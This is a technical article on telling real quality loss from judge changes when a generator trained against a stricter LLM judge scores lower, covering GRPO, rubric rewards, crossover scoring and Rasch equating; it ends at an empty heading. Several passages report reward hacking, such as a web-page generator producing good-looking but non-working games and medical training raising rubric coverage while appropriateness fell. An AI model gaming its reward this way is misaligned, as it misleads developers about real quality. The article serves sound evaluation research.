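# When a Generator Trained Against a Stricter Judge Scores Lower: Telling Real Quality Loss from a Change in the Judge

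## What a lower score after a stricter reward can mean

Language models produce many things that no program can simply mark right or wrong, such as medical advice, stories, teaching material and web pages. To improve such outputs, developers often use reinforcement learning against an automated judge. One model, the generator, writes outputs, and another model, the judge, scores them. Training adjusts the generator to raise this score, which is called the reward. Papers on reinforcement learning usually call the generator the policy, and some call the judge a verifier. The judge includes its prompt, criteria and settings as well as the model. All of these affect the score, so changing any of them makes a new version of the judge.

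Judges make mistakes, and training tends to teach the generator to exploit them. Developers respond by making the judge stricter and training the generator again. Sometimes the new mean score is lower than the old one. This drop is hard to interpret because the mean depends on both the outputs and the scoring, and both may have changed.

*CogEvol* (2026), a technical report from the company CogEvol and Tsinghua University, describes training models to turn a course brief into slides or interactive web pages. The reward for web pages relied on screenshots, and the generator learned to make games that looked good but did not work. The team then hardened the reward by having a program operate each page's controls in a browser and giving zero to any page that never responds. Under the hardened reward, the larger of the two generators scored 57.6 out of 100 on games, while a twin trained with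 the same recipe but the old reward scored 18.8. On code playgrounds, however, the generator with the hardened reward scored 53.6, below the twin's 59.1. The team lists that gap among its open problems and is unsure how much of it is "real quality loss rather than judge calibration".

### From a judge's verdict to a training signal

Many judges work from a rubric, a written list of criteria with a weight for each. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, describe a common arrangement. The judge reads the query, the output and a single criterion, and returns true or false. After it has gone through the list, the reward is

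$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $z_k$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion satisfied and 0 if not. Suppose a rubric for a question about a feverish child gives 5 points for explaining when to call a doctor, 3 for asking the child's age and 2 for mentioning fluids. An answer that covers the doctor and the fluids but never asks about age earns 7/10, or 0.7.

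The reward then goes to a training algorithm, in much of this work Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the generator writes a group of outputs, often eight, and the judge scores them all. GRPO compares each reward with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, $A_i$, is the output's advantage. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *SVoT* (2026) explains that comparing outputs within the group removes the need for a separate model to estimate the expected reward.

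Zhang and colleagues give an example group in which six outputs receive a reward of 0.8, one receives 0.6 and one receives 0. The mean is 0.675 and the standard deviation about 0.263, so the six best outputs get an advantage of about +0.47 each, and the output with a reward of 0 gets −2.56. Although 0.6 is a respectable reward, the output that received it gets −0.28 because the group mean is higher.

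*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) includes a proof that adding or subtracting the same constant from every reward in a group has no effect under GRPO. A judge that takes ten points off every output therefore lowers the reported mean without changing what the generator learns. To change what it learns, a stricter reward has to reorder the outputs within groups, change the relative distances between their rewards, or separate outputs that used to tie. When all eight rewards are equal, every numerator is zero and the prompt contributes no signal. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) shows the usual safeguard against division by zero in this case, a small constant in the denominator. So if the new reward did change the outputs, it did so because it was stricter on some outputs in a group than on others.

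### How a judge becomes stricter

A score can fall because the judge's model was replaced, even when the outputs are the same. *OneDayAgent* (2026), which describes a system for long agent tasks, reports losing access to the model that had judged its March run. When the successor model scored the same run under identical settings, the result fell from 80.39% to 77.27%. The new judge checked whether files existed, whereas the old one had accepted the agent's claim that they did. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that a newer judge model does not consistently raise or lower scores. In the comparisons in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), changing only the judge's model moved its leniency rate by an average of 23.2 percentage points.

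A new prompt can also change the scores an unchanged judge model gives. *Who Drifted* (2026) used a deliberately harsh scoring prompt that told the judge to keep the top score for flawless work and to pick the lower score when torn between two. Less obvious edits also matter. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* found that a long, detailed prompt cut the leniency rate from 81.3% to 52.4%, while accuracy stayed about the same. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), changing only the rating scale shifted normalized scores by about 0.10 and put roughly 20% of texts in a different category. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) reports deviations above 50 points out of 100 for two small judge models when only the numerical range changed.

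Developers can also change what the judge checks or how they combine its verdicts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes a reward that groups criteria and gives credit for a group only if the output meets every criterion in it. If the three criteria about the feverish child form one such group, the answer that earned 0.7 now earns 0, even though no verdict has changed. For an output that has an independent 0.8 probability of meeting each of four equally weighted criteria, the expected reward is 0.8 with a weighted sum but 0.41 with an all-or-nothing group.

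A hard failure gate goes further and sets the whole reward to zero when some condition fails. In *CogEvol*, interactivity carried a quarter of the total weight, so without the gate, a page with attractive graphics but no working interaction could still score in the middle of the scale. Changes like this alter the standard itself, whereas a new model or scale may not. An output that is as good as before by the old criteria can then be worse by the new ones. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) therefore recommends that developers review each added, deleted or rewritten check as they would a change to code.

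### Five explanations of the drop

The simplest explanation is that the new judge is more severe, giving lower scores to outputs of the same quality. The 3.12 points that *OneDayAgent* lost are a clear example because the outputs were identical. At one stage of the *CogEvol* project, a rebuilt judge lowered all scores by about 25 points. When the generator changes at the same time, the score change combines the judge's severity with any other effects. *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (2026), on audio descriptions for video, acknowledges that some jumps in its quality scores reflect both generator gains and a change of judge.

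A lower score can also mean that the outputs got worse. A stricter reward can push a generator toward caution, padding or anything else its criteria favour. *QUBRIC* (2026) varied the training judge, whose scores serve as the reward, and kept the data, starting model and training settings fixed. One judge rewarded longer answers, and the generator trained with it hit the length limit more often. Overall quality was comparable across the judges, so the damage was slight in this case.

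A third explanation puts the fault in the old score. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the quality the judge is meant to measure, $B$ is the judge's bias and $\epsilon$ is noise. A generator can raise $J$ by raising $B$. Score inflation is the part of a score that comes from the judge's errors. A generator that stops benefiting from those errors will lose this inflation without getting worse.

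Judges differ greatly in how much they offer to exploit. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared several candidate judges with a reference panel, that is, stronger judges that they kept out of training and used only for evaluation. On medical answers, GPT-OSS-120B gave credit that the panel's majority denied in 4.8% of its verdicts. For GPT-4o-mini the figure was 10.3%, and for Qwen3-30B-A3B it was 37.1%. (The panel is itself made of language models, so this is a comparison with better judges and not with the truth.)

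Something else in the evaluation may have changed. *CogEvol* reports a bug that sent generators a general template instead of the user's topic. Fixing it reduced an apparent gain over two training runs from 11.6 points to 4.8. Length limits can also affect scores. On an external benchmark in the same report, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 52.67 when a limit cut off its outputs and 57.60 when the limit was raised. That 4.93-point difference, from the same generator, is nearly as large as the disputed gap on code playgrounds.

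Some drops are due to chance. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) reran an unchanged judge on a benchmark of pairwise comparisons. The overall score moved by only about a point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Such changes largely cancel out over many prompts but may not over a few. *CogEvol* tested code playgrounds on 18 cases, with one output per case and generator. Each case can therefore change the mean by up to 5.6 points, so a single page that went from the bottom of the scale to the top could produce the whole 5.5-point gap. Training adds further randomness, which repeated scoring cannot reveal. Mahmoud and colleagues, for instance, had enough compute for only one training run per configuration.

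### Whether the reporting judge changed too

Two situations produce nearly the same sentence in a paper ("after we tightened the reward, the score fell") and call for different reasoning.

In one case, the judge that reports the scores has changed along with the reward, so the old generator's mean score comes from the old judge and the new generator's from the new judge. All five explanations are possible, and the difference between the two means is of little use until someone separates those explanations.

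In the other case, only the training reward changed, and one fixed judge scores both generators. By Wang and colleagues' equation, the difference between the mean scores is then the difference in true quality, plus the difference in how much the judge's bias favours each set of outputs, plus noise. Constant harshness cancels out, but a bias that depends on the kind of output remains. For example, if the judge scores long answers higher regardless of quality and the old generator wrote longer ones, the new generator loses points even if its answers are just as good.

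The *CogEvol* gap is a case with a fixed judge, because one version of the hardened scorer produced both the 53.6 and the 59.1. *CogEvol* describes the hardened reward as one that "prices code playgrounds more harshly than its predecessor", but a general shift in severity from the old scorer to the new one cannot explain a difference between two scores that both come from the new one. The lower-scoring generator was also trained against this scorer, which one would expect to help it. Both generators improved on the checkpoint from which this stage of training began, which had scored 50.7 on code playgrounds, so the "loss" means only that one generator gained less than the other.

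The word "calibration" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. It can mean how well a judge's scores match human ratings in both level and order, or the process of adjusting the judge to improve that match, which can fail. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of calibrating a judge of code quality, with tighter score definitions and hard caps for known defects, and concludes that the tuning had fitted a subset of ten cases rather than human judgement in general. In *CogEvol*, "calibrating the judge" mostly means rewriting its prompts so that scores spread across the scale. Calibration could explain the gap on code playgrounds only if the fixed scorer underrated one generator's pages more than the other's. Harshness that varies with the kind of output is called differential severity, and detecting it requires a comparison with human ratings or other independent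 evidence.

| Explanation | Open if the reporting judge changed? | Open if it stayed fixed? | Check that addresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsher scoring of equal outputs | Yes | Only as differential severity | Score old and new outputs with both judges; put the judges on one scale; compare both with human ratings |
| Worse outputs | Yes | Yes | Human ratings; retraining with only the reward changed; tests for particular kinds of damage |
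| Lost score inflation | Yes | Yes, if the fixed judge shares the old judge's errors | Score the old outputs with a reference judge and with people |
| Another change in the evaluation | Yes | Yes | Rerun both generators with the same prompts, length limit and sampling settings |
| Chance | Yes | Yes | Repeat the scoring; add test cases; repeat the training |

### Why the drop can look like reward hacking

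Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting errors or gaps in the reward, without improving what the reward is supposed to measure. Researchers usually notice it when the training judge's score rises while some other measure falls. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), generators earned very high scores from their training judges while a stronger judge rated them lower and lower.

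A stricter reward can also produce what look like signs of hacking when the generator has only improved at some things and got worse at others. If the reward starts to credit working controls, for example, the generator may get better at controls and worse at something else. In *CogEvol*, the generator with the hardened reward beat its twin on games and on 3D pages (64.8 against 57.6) but trailed it on code playgrounds, diagrams and learning pages, so someone who looked only at the code scores might well suspect hacking.

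The two differ in whether the gains are real. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes medical training that raised rubric coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness, scored on physician-written criteria not used in training, from 54.1 to 26.0. The same judge scored both, so the divergence came from the criteria it applied. Judges who saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers, and together these results are good evidence of hacking.

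The gains in *CogEvol* look sounder. Human testers could enter and play all eight games in their sample from the retrained generator, though the sample was small and the prompts differed from those of the earlier round. If the generator had hacked the hardened reward, the hardened scorer's marks for code playgrounds should have been higher, but they were lower. A trade-off between page types fits the results better, and so does chance, since there were only 18 code cases.

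## Score the old and new outputs with both judges

When the reporting judge changed along with the generator, the two reported means come from different judges. If the team saved the old outputs and can still run the old judge, it can compute two more means by scoring the old outputs with the new judge and the new outputs with the old judge. This takes some extra judge calls and no training.

$G_0$ and $G_1$ are the old and new generators, and $J_0$ and $J_1$ are the old and new judges. $J_1(G_0)$ is the mean score the new judge gives the old generator's outputs, and the other three combinations are defined the same way. Both generators have to answer the same prompts.

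### Two ways to split one drop

Subtracting $J_1(G_0)$ and adding it back splits the reported change into two parts:

$$J_1(G_1) - J_0(G_0) = [J_1(G_0) - J_0(G_0)] + [J_1(G_1) - J_1(G_0)]$$

Only the judge changes in the first bracket, and only the generator changes in the second.

Here is a constructed example with 400 prompts and a scale from 1 to 10:

| | Old generator $G_0$ | New generator $G_1$ |
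|---|---|---|
| Old judge $J_0$ | 8.2 | 7.6 |
| New judge $J_1$ | 5.9 | 6.8 |

The team would report a drop of 1.4, from 8.2 to 6.8. By the formula, the change of judge lowered the score by 2.3 and the change of generator raised it by 0.9. So the generator improved, and the score fell only because the new judge is harsher.

But the team could just as well have gone through the other corner of the table:

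$$J_1(G_1) - J_0(G_0) = [J_0(G_1) - J_0(G_0)] + [J_1(G_1) - J_0(G_1)]$$

Now the change of generator accounts for −0.6 and the change of judge for −0.8. The total is still −1.4, but by this split the generator got worse. Both splits are arithmetically correct and use the same four numbers.

The gap between them is the interaction:

$$I = [J_1(G_1) - J_1(G_0)] - [J_0(G_1) - J_0(G_0)] = 0.9 - (-0.6) = 1.5$$

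If the new judge is harsher by the same amount on both generators' outputs, the interaction is zero and the two splits agree. In the example, the new judge scored the old outputs 2.3 points lower than the old judge did, but the new outputs only 0.8 points lower, so the four means show differential severity.

A common solution is to average the two splits, which gives +0.15 for the generator and −1.55 for the judge. A reader who saw only those figures would conclude that the generator had barely changed, which neither judge's scores support. A report that gives such an average should therefore also give the interaction.

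### How far a new judge can move the score of old outputs

Changing the judge can shift scores a great deal even when the outputs stay the same. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* (ICLR 2026), Zhu had ChatGPT score the same eight saved Gemini outputs with three versions of a judge prompt. The mean score was 0.0 out of 10 with the first version, 8.0 with the second and 10.0 with the third. With the first prompt, ChatGPT marked all eight outputs as breaking a required three-section format, and with the other two it marked none. This is an extreme case, because there were only eight outputs and a format failure seems to have pulled the whole score to zero.

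*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) gives a better idea of how much a change of judge usually shifts scores. Twelve judges, including five pairs of older and newer models, scored 977 Portuguese student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 raised the mean by 45 points, and moving from 4.5 to 4.6 lowered it by 133. The other three changes shifted it by −19, −71 and +125. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally good year groups, the change of judge alone would lower the mean score by 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores.

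### Where an interaction comes from

If the new judge is harsher on weak outputs than on strong ones, it will penalize the weaker generator more, and an interaction will appear without any reward hacking. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* reports such a case. When Gemma 4 replaced Gemma 3 as the judge of research proposals, it was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the third of proposals that human reviewers rated lowest, and more lenient by 0.43 on the third they rated highest.

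A judge's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the answers, even when they look equally hard to judge. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges pairs of answers, one correct and one with a planted error, and counted how often each judge picked the correct one. GPT-4o wrote the original flawed answers. For 200 of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote new flawed answers, with the same correct answers, error types and instructions. An automated check rated the two sets of errors about equally subtle (3.82 and 3.88 out of 5), but every judge was less accurate on the Claude-written set, by 17.8 points on average and by as much as 40.

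The judges largely kept their ranking when the generator changed, except on errors of omission, but their accuracy fell by different amounts. On fabricated facts, Llama-3.3-70B lost 40 points as a judge and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 22, an interaction of 18 points between judge and generator. Li and colleagues measured accuracy on pairs, not severity on a scale, so these figures don't translate into points on a rubric. They do mean that a judge checked for accuracy on the old generator's outputs may be less accurate on the new generator's.

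Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, ran a full two-by-two comparison of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5.5. Both models reviewed the same conference submissions. Opus 4.6 put 82% of the main sample on the accept side, and Opus 5.5 put 12% there. Guo then removed the scores from the written critiques and had each model rate both sets. When the raters could also see the paper, replacing Opus 4.6's critiques with Opus 5.5's lowered the accept share by 50 points with Opus 4.6 as the rater and by 23 points with Opus 5.5 as the rater. The interaction, which is the difference between those two drops, was +27 points, with a 95% interval from 9 to 45 on 22 papers.

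On average over the two sets, Opus 5.5 was the harsher rater by 14 points. Combined with the interaction, that means nearly all of its extra harshness fell on the older version's critiques. When the raters saw only the critiques, the interaction turned negative (−20 and −12 points in two runs). So the same pair of judges can show opposite interactions depending on what else is in front of them, and all four cells need the same inputs. (A lower accept share here means that a critique argued more strongly for rejection. It doesn't mean that the critique was worse, so Guo's numbers illustrate the method and not a loss of quality.)

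### Why these two judges cannot settle it

In the constructed example, using 4,000 prompts instead of 400 would make all four means more precise, but we still wouldn't know whether the generator improved by 0.9 or declined by 0.6.

Earlier, a judge's score was written as true quality plus bias plus noise. Let $\Delta Q$ be the change in true quality from the old outputs to the new ones, and let $b_0$ and $b_1$ be the change in each judge's bias between the same two sets. With enough prompts the noise averages out, which leaves

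$$\Delta Q + b_0 = -0.6 \qquad\qquad \Delta Q + b_1 = 0.9$$

There are two equations and three unknowns. Subtracting one from the other gives $b_1 - b_0 = 1.5$, the interaction again, and $\Delta Q$ drops out. Many stories fit:

- Quality rose by 0.9 and the new judge is unbiased between the generators. Then $b_0 = -1.5$: the old generator had been exploiting the old judge's errors, and the new one stopped.
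- Quality fell by 0.6 and the old judge is the unbiased one. Then $b_1 = 1.5$, and the new generator has learned to exploit the new judge.
- Quality did not change. Each generator picked up some undeserved credit from the judge it trained against, 0.6 points in one case and 0.9 in the other.
- Quality fell by 2. Both judges favour something about the new outputs, such as their length, and the new judge favours it more.

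If the new judge also applies a different standard, for example by adding a hard failure gate, there is no single $\Delta Q$, and the team has to decide which standard it wants.

A newer or larger judge is not necessarily more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested this on four fixed sets of answers with reference verdicts, using Qwen3 judges from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and each MiniMax release from M2 to M2.7. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions on the same dataset, only two showed a reliable gain in accuracy. Both were between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next, and on one dataset that step raised accuracy from 0.463 to 0.617. No MiniMax release changed accuracy on pairs by more than 0.022. On another dataset the largest Qwen3 judge scored slightly lower than the smallest, 0.769 against 0.779.

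Yang and colleagues call this problem evaluator-replacement ambiguity. After a swap, a score may move because the new judge is more capable, has different biases, or fails on a different part of the benchmark, or because the software parses its replies differently. Their experiments measured accuracy, not severity, so they don't show how far a MiniMax upgrade would move a mean score. But they are a good reason not to favour the judge with the higher version number when the two judges disagree. There is even less reason to favour a judge that is stricter only because someone rewrote its prompt. Settling the disagreement takes other evidence, above all human ratings of both sets of outputs.

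### What the four scores can look like

The reported drop of 1.4 can occur in very different situations. In the table below, $J_0(G_0)$ is always 8.2 and $J_1(G_1)$ is always 6.8, while the two extra scores, $J_0(G_1)$ and $J_1(G_0)$, vary.

| $J_0(G_1)$ | $J_1(G_0)$ | Generator change by old judge | Generator change by new judge | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2 | 6.8 | 0 | 0 | The new judge is harsher and quality is about the same |
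| 7.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | −0.7 | The outputs got worse |
| 8.7 | 5.9 | +0.5 | +0.9 | The outputs got better and harsher scoring hides it |
| 7.6 | 5.9 | −0.6 | +0.9 | Undecided: each judge favours the generator trained against it |
| 8.7 | 7.5 | +0.5 | −0.7 | Suspect the training run or the evaluation |

A decline under both judges is good evidence of a real quality loss. The new generator was trained against the new judge, so that judge's errors should tend to favour it. If it still scores below the old generator under that judge, its quality has probably fallen. *CogEvol* reports half of this pattern for code playgrounds, where the new judge scores the new generator 5.5 points below the old one ($J_1(G_1) - J_1(G_0) = -5.5$). The case for a real loss would be stronger if the old judge also scored the new generator's pages lower.

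By the same logic, if both judges score the new outputs higher than the old ones, the new outputs are probably better, since the old judge's errors should favour the old generator. The reported drop then comes entirely from the change of judge. In both cases, the conclusion could be wrong if the judges share a bias, such as giving extra credit for length.

The new outputs may score lower than the old ones with the old judge but higher with the new judge. This pattern is likely to be common, because we should expect it whenever generators learn some of their own judge's quirks. It can occur whether real quality has improved, declined or stayed the same.

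If the new outputs score higher than the old ones with the old judge but lower with the new judge, the result is odd, because the new generator does worse on the reward it was trained for. The training may have been too short, or the new reward may have given too little signal. A mislabelled file or the wrong prompt version could also cause this, so both are worth checking for.

When both judges' scores move in the same direction but by different amounts, only the direction of the change is clear. Part of the difference may only reflect how widely each judge spreads its scores, which converting them to a common scale can correct. A change near zero is also a reason to check the score distribution. The newer Mistral judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* gave 93% of proposals the same score, and a judge like that will give any two generators nearly the same average score.

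### Running the comparison

The first step is to record each judge's exact version, the code that parses its replies, and the date. The date matters because a hosted model can change while its name stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes running the same protocol on the same dated GPT-4o endpoint in May and June 2026. An effect that averaged 1.18 in May was exactly zero in all eight June runs, which the paper attributes to an unannounced update. This is a single case, but *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also found that a model's behaviour shifted between June and August, and warns that behaviour can change even when the weights are pinned.

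It's better to rescore all four cells within a few days than to reuse the old generator's original score. If the old judge now gives the old outputs 7.7 where it once gave 8.2, either the judge has drifted or repeated scoring is noisier than expected, and the original 8.2 should stay out of the table. Waiting is also risky because a provider can cut off access to a model, as one did with Claude Sonnet 4 partway through Sunkavalli's study.

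The code that reads the judge's replies needs to log its failures. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, two judges debated before giving a verdict, and accuracy rose by as much as 0.317. But the code counted an unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A and didn't record how often this happened, so the team could not say how much of the gain came from the debate.

Both generators should answer the same prompts so the team can compare scores prompt by prompt, which removes variation in prompt difficulty from the comparison. To estimate uncertainty, the team can draw 400 prompts at random with replacement, keeping each prompt's outputs and scores together, and recompute the score change between generators under each judge and the interaction. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results for each quantity is its interval. Guo used 2,000 draws.

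In the constructed example, suppose the prompt-by-prompt differences between the generators have a standard deviation of 2 points with either judge. With 400 prompts, the standard error is $2/\sqrt{400} = 0.1$, so the interval is roughly 0.7 to 1.1 for the gain of 0.9 and −0.8 to −0.4 for the decline of 0.6. Both intervals exclude zero, so the judges' disagreement isn't noise. With 18 prompts, the margin would be about ±1, and neither change would be distinguishable from zero.

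Scoring each output several times shows how much a judge's scores vary. For Sunkavalli's twelve judges, one or two calls per essay were enough for reproducible scores. Further calls made the scores more stable but did not reduce their bias. Repeats are therefore worth paying for until the judge's noise is small compared with the difference being measured. After that, the money is better spent on more prompts.

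Length limits should be the same for both generators and high enough that neither hits them often. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small model on medical questions with five different judges. With outputs cut off at about 1,000 tokens, the copy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as judge hit the limit on 97.0% of 1,000 test prompts, against 4.2% for the untrained model. The trained copy scored 0.208 and the untrained model 0.266, an apparent loss. On the full test set with a limit of 8,192 tokens, all five trained copies scored at least 0.296 and the untrained model scored 0.257. The prompts were not identical in the two tests, but the untrained model's score barely changed, so the apparent loss probably came from the shorter limit, which was the same for both models but cut off the trained copy's answers far more often.

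Finally, the judge can see both generators' answers to a prompt, without labels, and pick the better one. A judge's general harshness doesn't affect this choice, so the result is a useful check on the change in the generator's scores. The order of the answers does affect it. MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when Yang and colleagues swapped the two answers, so the judge needs to see each pair in both orders, with a reversal counted as a tie. A verdict that holds in both orders can still be wrong. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 80.9% of pairs but was right both times on only 61.0%.

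Removing the generator's name may not fully blind the comparison, since style can reveal which generator wrote an output or sway the judge directly. Guo had the critiques rewritten in a neutral template that kept every technical point and dropped the evaluative wording. After the rewrite, the gap between the two versions' critiques, as rated by an outside model, shrank from 35 points to 24. Rewriting both generators' outputs this way can show how much of the score difference depends on wording, provided that wording isn't part of what the generator is supposed to do well.

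## Put the two judges on one scale

Part of the interaction in the constructed example may come only from differences in how the judges use the 1-to-10 scale. Examiners have the same problem when different people mark different essays. They have both raters score some of the same essays, then convert one rater's scores to the other's scale, which they call equating. Any disagreement that remains after the conversion needs another explanation.

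This only helps when the reporting judge has changed, so it has no bearing on the code-playground gap in *CogEvol*.

### Severity in the Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989 for exams marked by people, gives severity an exact meaning. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, write it as

$$\log \frac{P(c+1)}{P(c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

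The left side compares $P(c)$, the probability that the rater gives the score $c$, with $P(c+1)$, the probability of the next score up. On the right, $\theta_i$ is the quality of output $i$, $\rho_r$ is the severity of rater $r$, who can be a person or a model, and $\delta_d$ is how hard it is to score well on criterion $d$. $\tau_c$ is the difficulty of the step from $c$ to $c+1$, since going from 4 to 5 may be harder than going from 2 to 3. All four terms are in logits, the unit of log-odds.

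Suppose an output has a quality of 1, the criterion has a difficulty of 0, and the step from 3 to 4 has a threshold of 0.5. For a judge with severity 0, the log-odds of a 4 over a 3 are 0.5, so the judge gives a 4 about 1.6 times as often as a 3. For a judge with severity 1, the log-odds are −0.5, so the judge gives a 4 0.6 times as often as a 3. Each extra logit of severity divides the odds by 2.7 at every step, for every output and every criterion.

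When one judge is harsher than another by a constant number of logits, the difference in points still depends on the quality of the output. On a 5-point scale with thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, one extra logit of severity lowers the expected score of a middling output from 3.0 to 2.1, but that of a very strong output only from 4.8 to 4.5, because the strong output is close to the top of the scale. Raw means can therefore show an interaction even when one judge is uniformly harsher. This effect doesn't explain the interaction in the constructed example. The old judge scored the old outputs nearer the top, so they should have lost fewer points than the new outputs, but they lost more.

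The scale also needs a zero point, since adding 1 to every quality and every severity doesn't change any prediction. Cong and colleagues set the average severity to zero. Sunkavalli set the severity of the human scores to zero, so a judge with a positive severity is harsher than the human reference.

For the same reason, both judges need to score some of the same outputs. If the old judge scored only the old outputs and the new judge only the new ones, an equal increase in the new judge's severity could hide a uniform improvement in the new outputs. The scores would look the same as if neither the generator nor the judge had changed.

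### What the model assumes

This formula gives each rater a single severity. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that models of this family usually treat severity as constant across everyone the rater scores, which may be unrealistic, and as independent of the order of rating. We can't take constant severity for granted when the generator has been retrained. The basic model also treats all raters as equally consistent.

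Another assumption is that a rater's scores on different criteria are independent once the four terms are known. When a judge scores five criteria in one call, a general impression can influence all five scores, an effect that examiners call halo. Sunkavalli found that scores on different criteria were so dependent that he treated the fitted model only as a description and checked each conclusion about severity against plain averages. Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the halo for the six cheaper judges he tested.

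When ratings don't fit the model, the usual statistical response is to add terms until they do. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) explain in *Rating the Raters* that the Rasch tradition instead keeps the model fixed and treats poor fit as information about the raters, the criteria or the concept. For example, misfit concentrated in the new generator's outputs is evidence of differential severity.

### Building an anchor set

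A team with two judges can often skip the full model, because plain averages lead to much the same conclusions when every judge scores every output. In Sunkavalli's data, the averages put the judges in the same order of severity as the model did. The team still needs an anchor set, a fixed collection of outputs that both judges score.

The anchors should cover the whole range of quality. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, the old Gemma judge scored the anchors within a two-point range, which left too little variation to estimate how many points on the new judge's scale equal one point on the old judge's. The anchors should also include outputs from both generators. If they come only from the old generator, we have to guess how the judges differ on the new generator's outputs.

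Hand-picked anchors can overstate or understate how much stricter a new judge is. Half of the 48 anchors in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* were clearly clean or clearly flawed research proposals. The newer Gemma judge was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than the old one on all 48 anchors, but only 0.11 stricter on a broader pool. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool. A random sample of ordinary outputs therefore belongs in the anchor set alongside the hand-picked cases.

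Recommendations for the number of anchors vary. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* puts the minimum near 24, as long as the judges still separate good outputs from bad. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) fitted conversions to human ratings and found that with fewer than about 40 anchors, the 95% interval for the benefit included zero. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) tried 8, 32 and 128 anchors and recommends 32. It also searched 1,000 candidate sets for the one that worked best on other judges, which helped a good deal with 8 anchors but hardly at all with 128.

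The conversion has to be fitted with the same prompt and rubric as the comparison, because one fitted under a different rubric may be useless. When Sunkavalli replaced a five-part rubric with a single overall score for the same essays, the changes in the judges' severity ranged from −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations.

### Three conversions

Suppose both judges in the running example score 100 anchors. The old judge, $J_0$, gives them a mean of 7.5 with a standard deviation of 1.2. The new judge, $J_1$, gives them a mean of 5.4 with a standard deviation of 1.6. The new judge is harsher and spreads its scores more widely.

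The simplest conversion is a mean offset, which adds the difference between the two judges' mean scores, here 2.1 points, to every score from $J_1$. This corrects for general harshness but not for the difference in spread.

Linear equating matches the standard deviations as well:

$$x' = 7.5 + \frac{1.2}{1.6}\,(x - 5.4)$$

A score one standard deviation above $J_1$'s anchor mean becomes a score one standard deviation above $J_0$'s. Applied to the two generators' means, the conversions give these results:

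| | Score from $J_1$ | After mean offset | After linear equating | Score $J_0$ actually gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old generator | 5.9 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| New generator | 6.8 | 8.9 | 8.6 | 7.6 |

Equipercentile equating matches ranks. If 60% of the anchors score below 5.9 with $J_1$, then 5.9 converts to whatever score has 60% of the anchors below it with $J_0$. This method can follow a curved relation between the two sets of scores, such as when one judge separates weak outputs well but bunches the strong ones near the top. However, the conversion is noisy, since with 100 anchors each percentile depends on a single output. The team also has to convert every output's score before averaging, because converting the mean along a curve does not give the mean of the converted scores.

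Linear equating resembles a regression of $J_0$'s scores on $J_1$'s, but the regression slope is the equating slope multiplied by the correlation between the judges. If the correlation is 0.7, an equating slope of 0.75 becomes a regression slope of about 0.53, and every difference between generators shrinks in proportion. Regression gives the best guess for a single output but understates the spread of the scores. Züfle and colleagues measured how far the judges' scores lay from the distribution of human scores. With 32 random anchors, matching the mean and standard deviation cut the average distance from 0.70 to 0.51, while a least-squares line raised it to 0.77.

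None of the linear conversions makes a judge better at telling good outputs from bad, because a line with a positive slope never changes the order of the scores. Züfle and colleagues fitted their conversion on recorded conversations between strangers and applied it to 200 customer-service calls, most of them with AI agents. The average distance between the judges' score distributions fell from 1.44 to 0.29. But most of the judges still picked the more successful of two calls no more often than a rule that always chose the shorter one, which was right 65.0% of the time. Human raters were right 84.2% of the time.

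### The miss on the new generator

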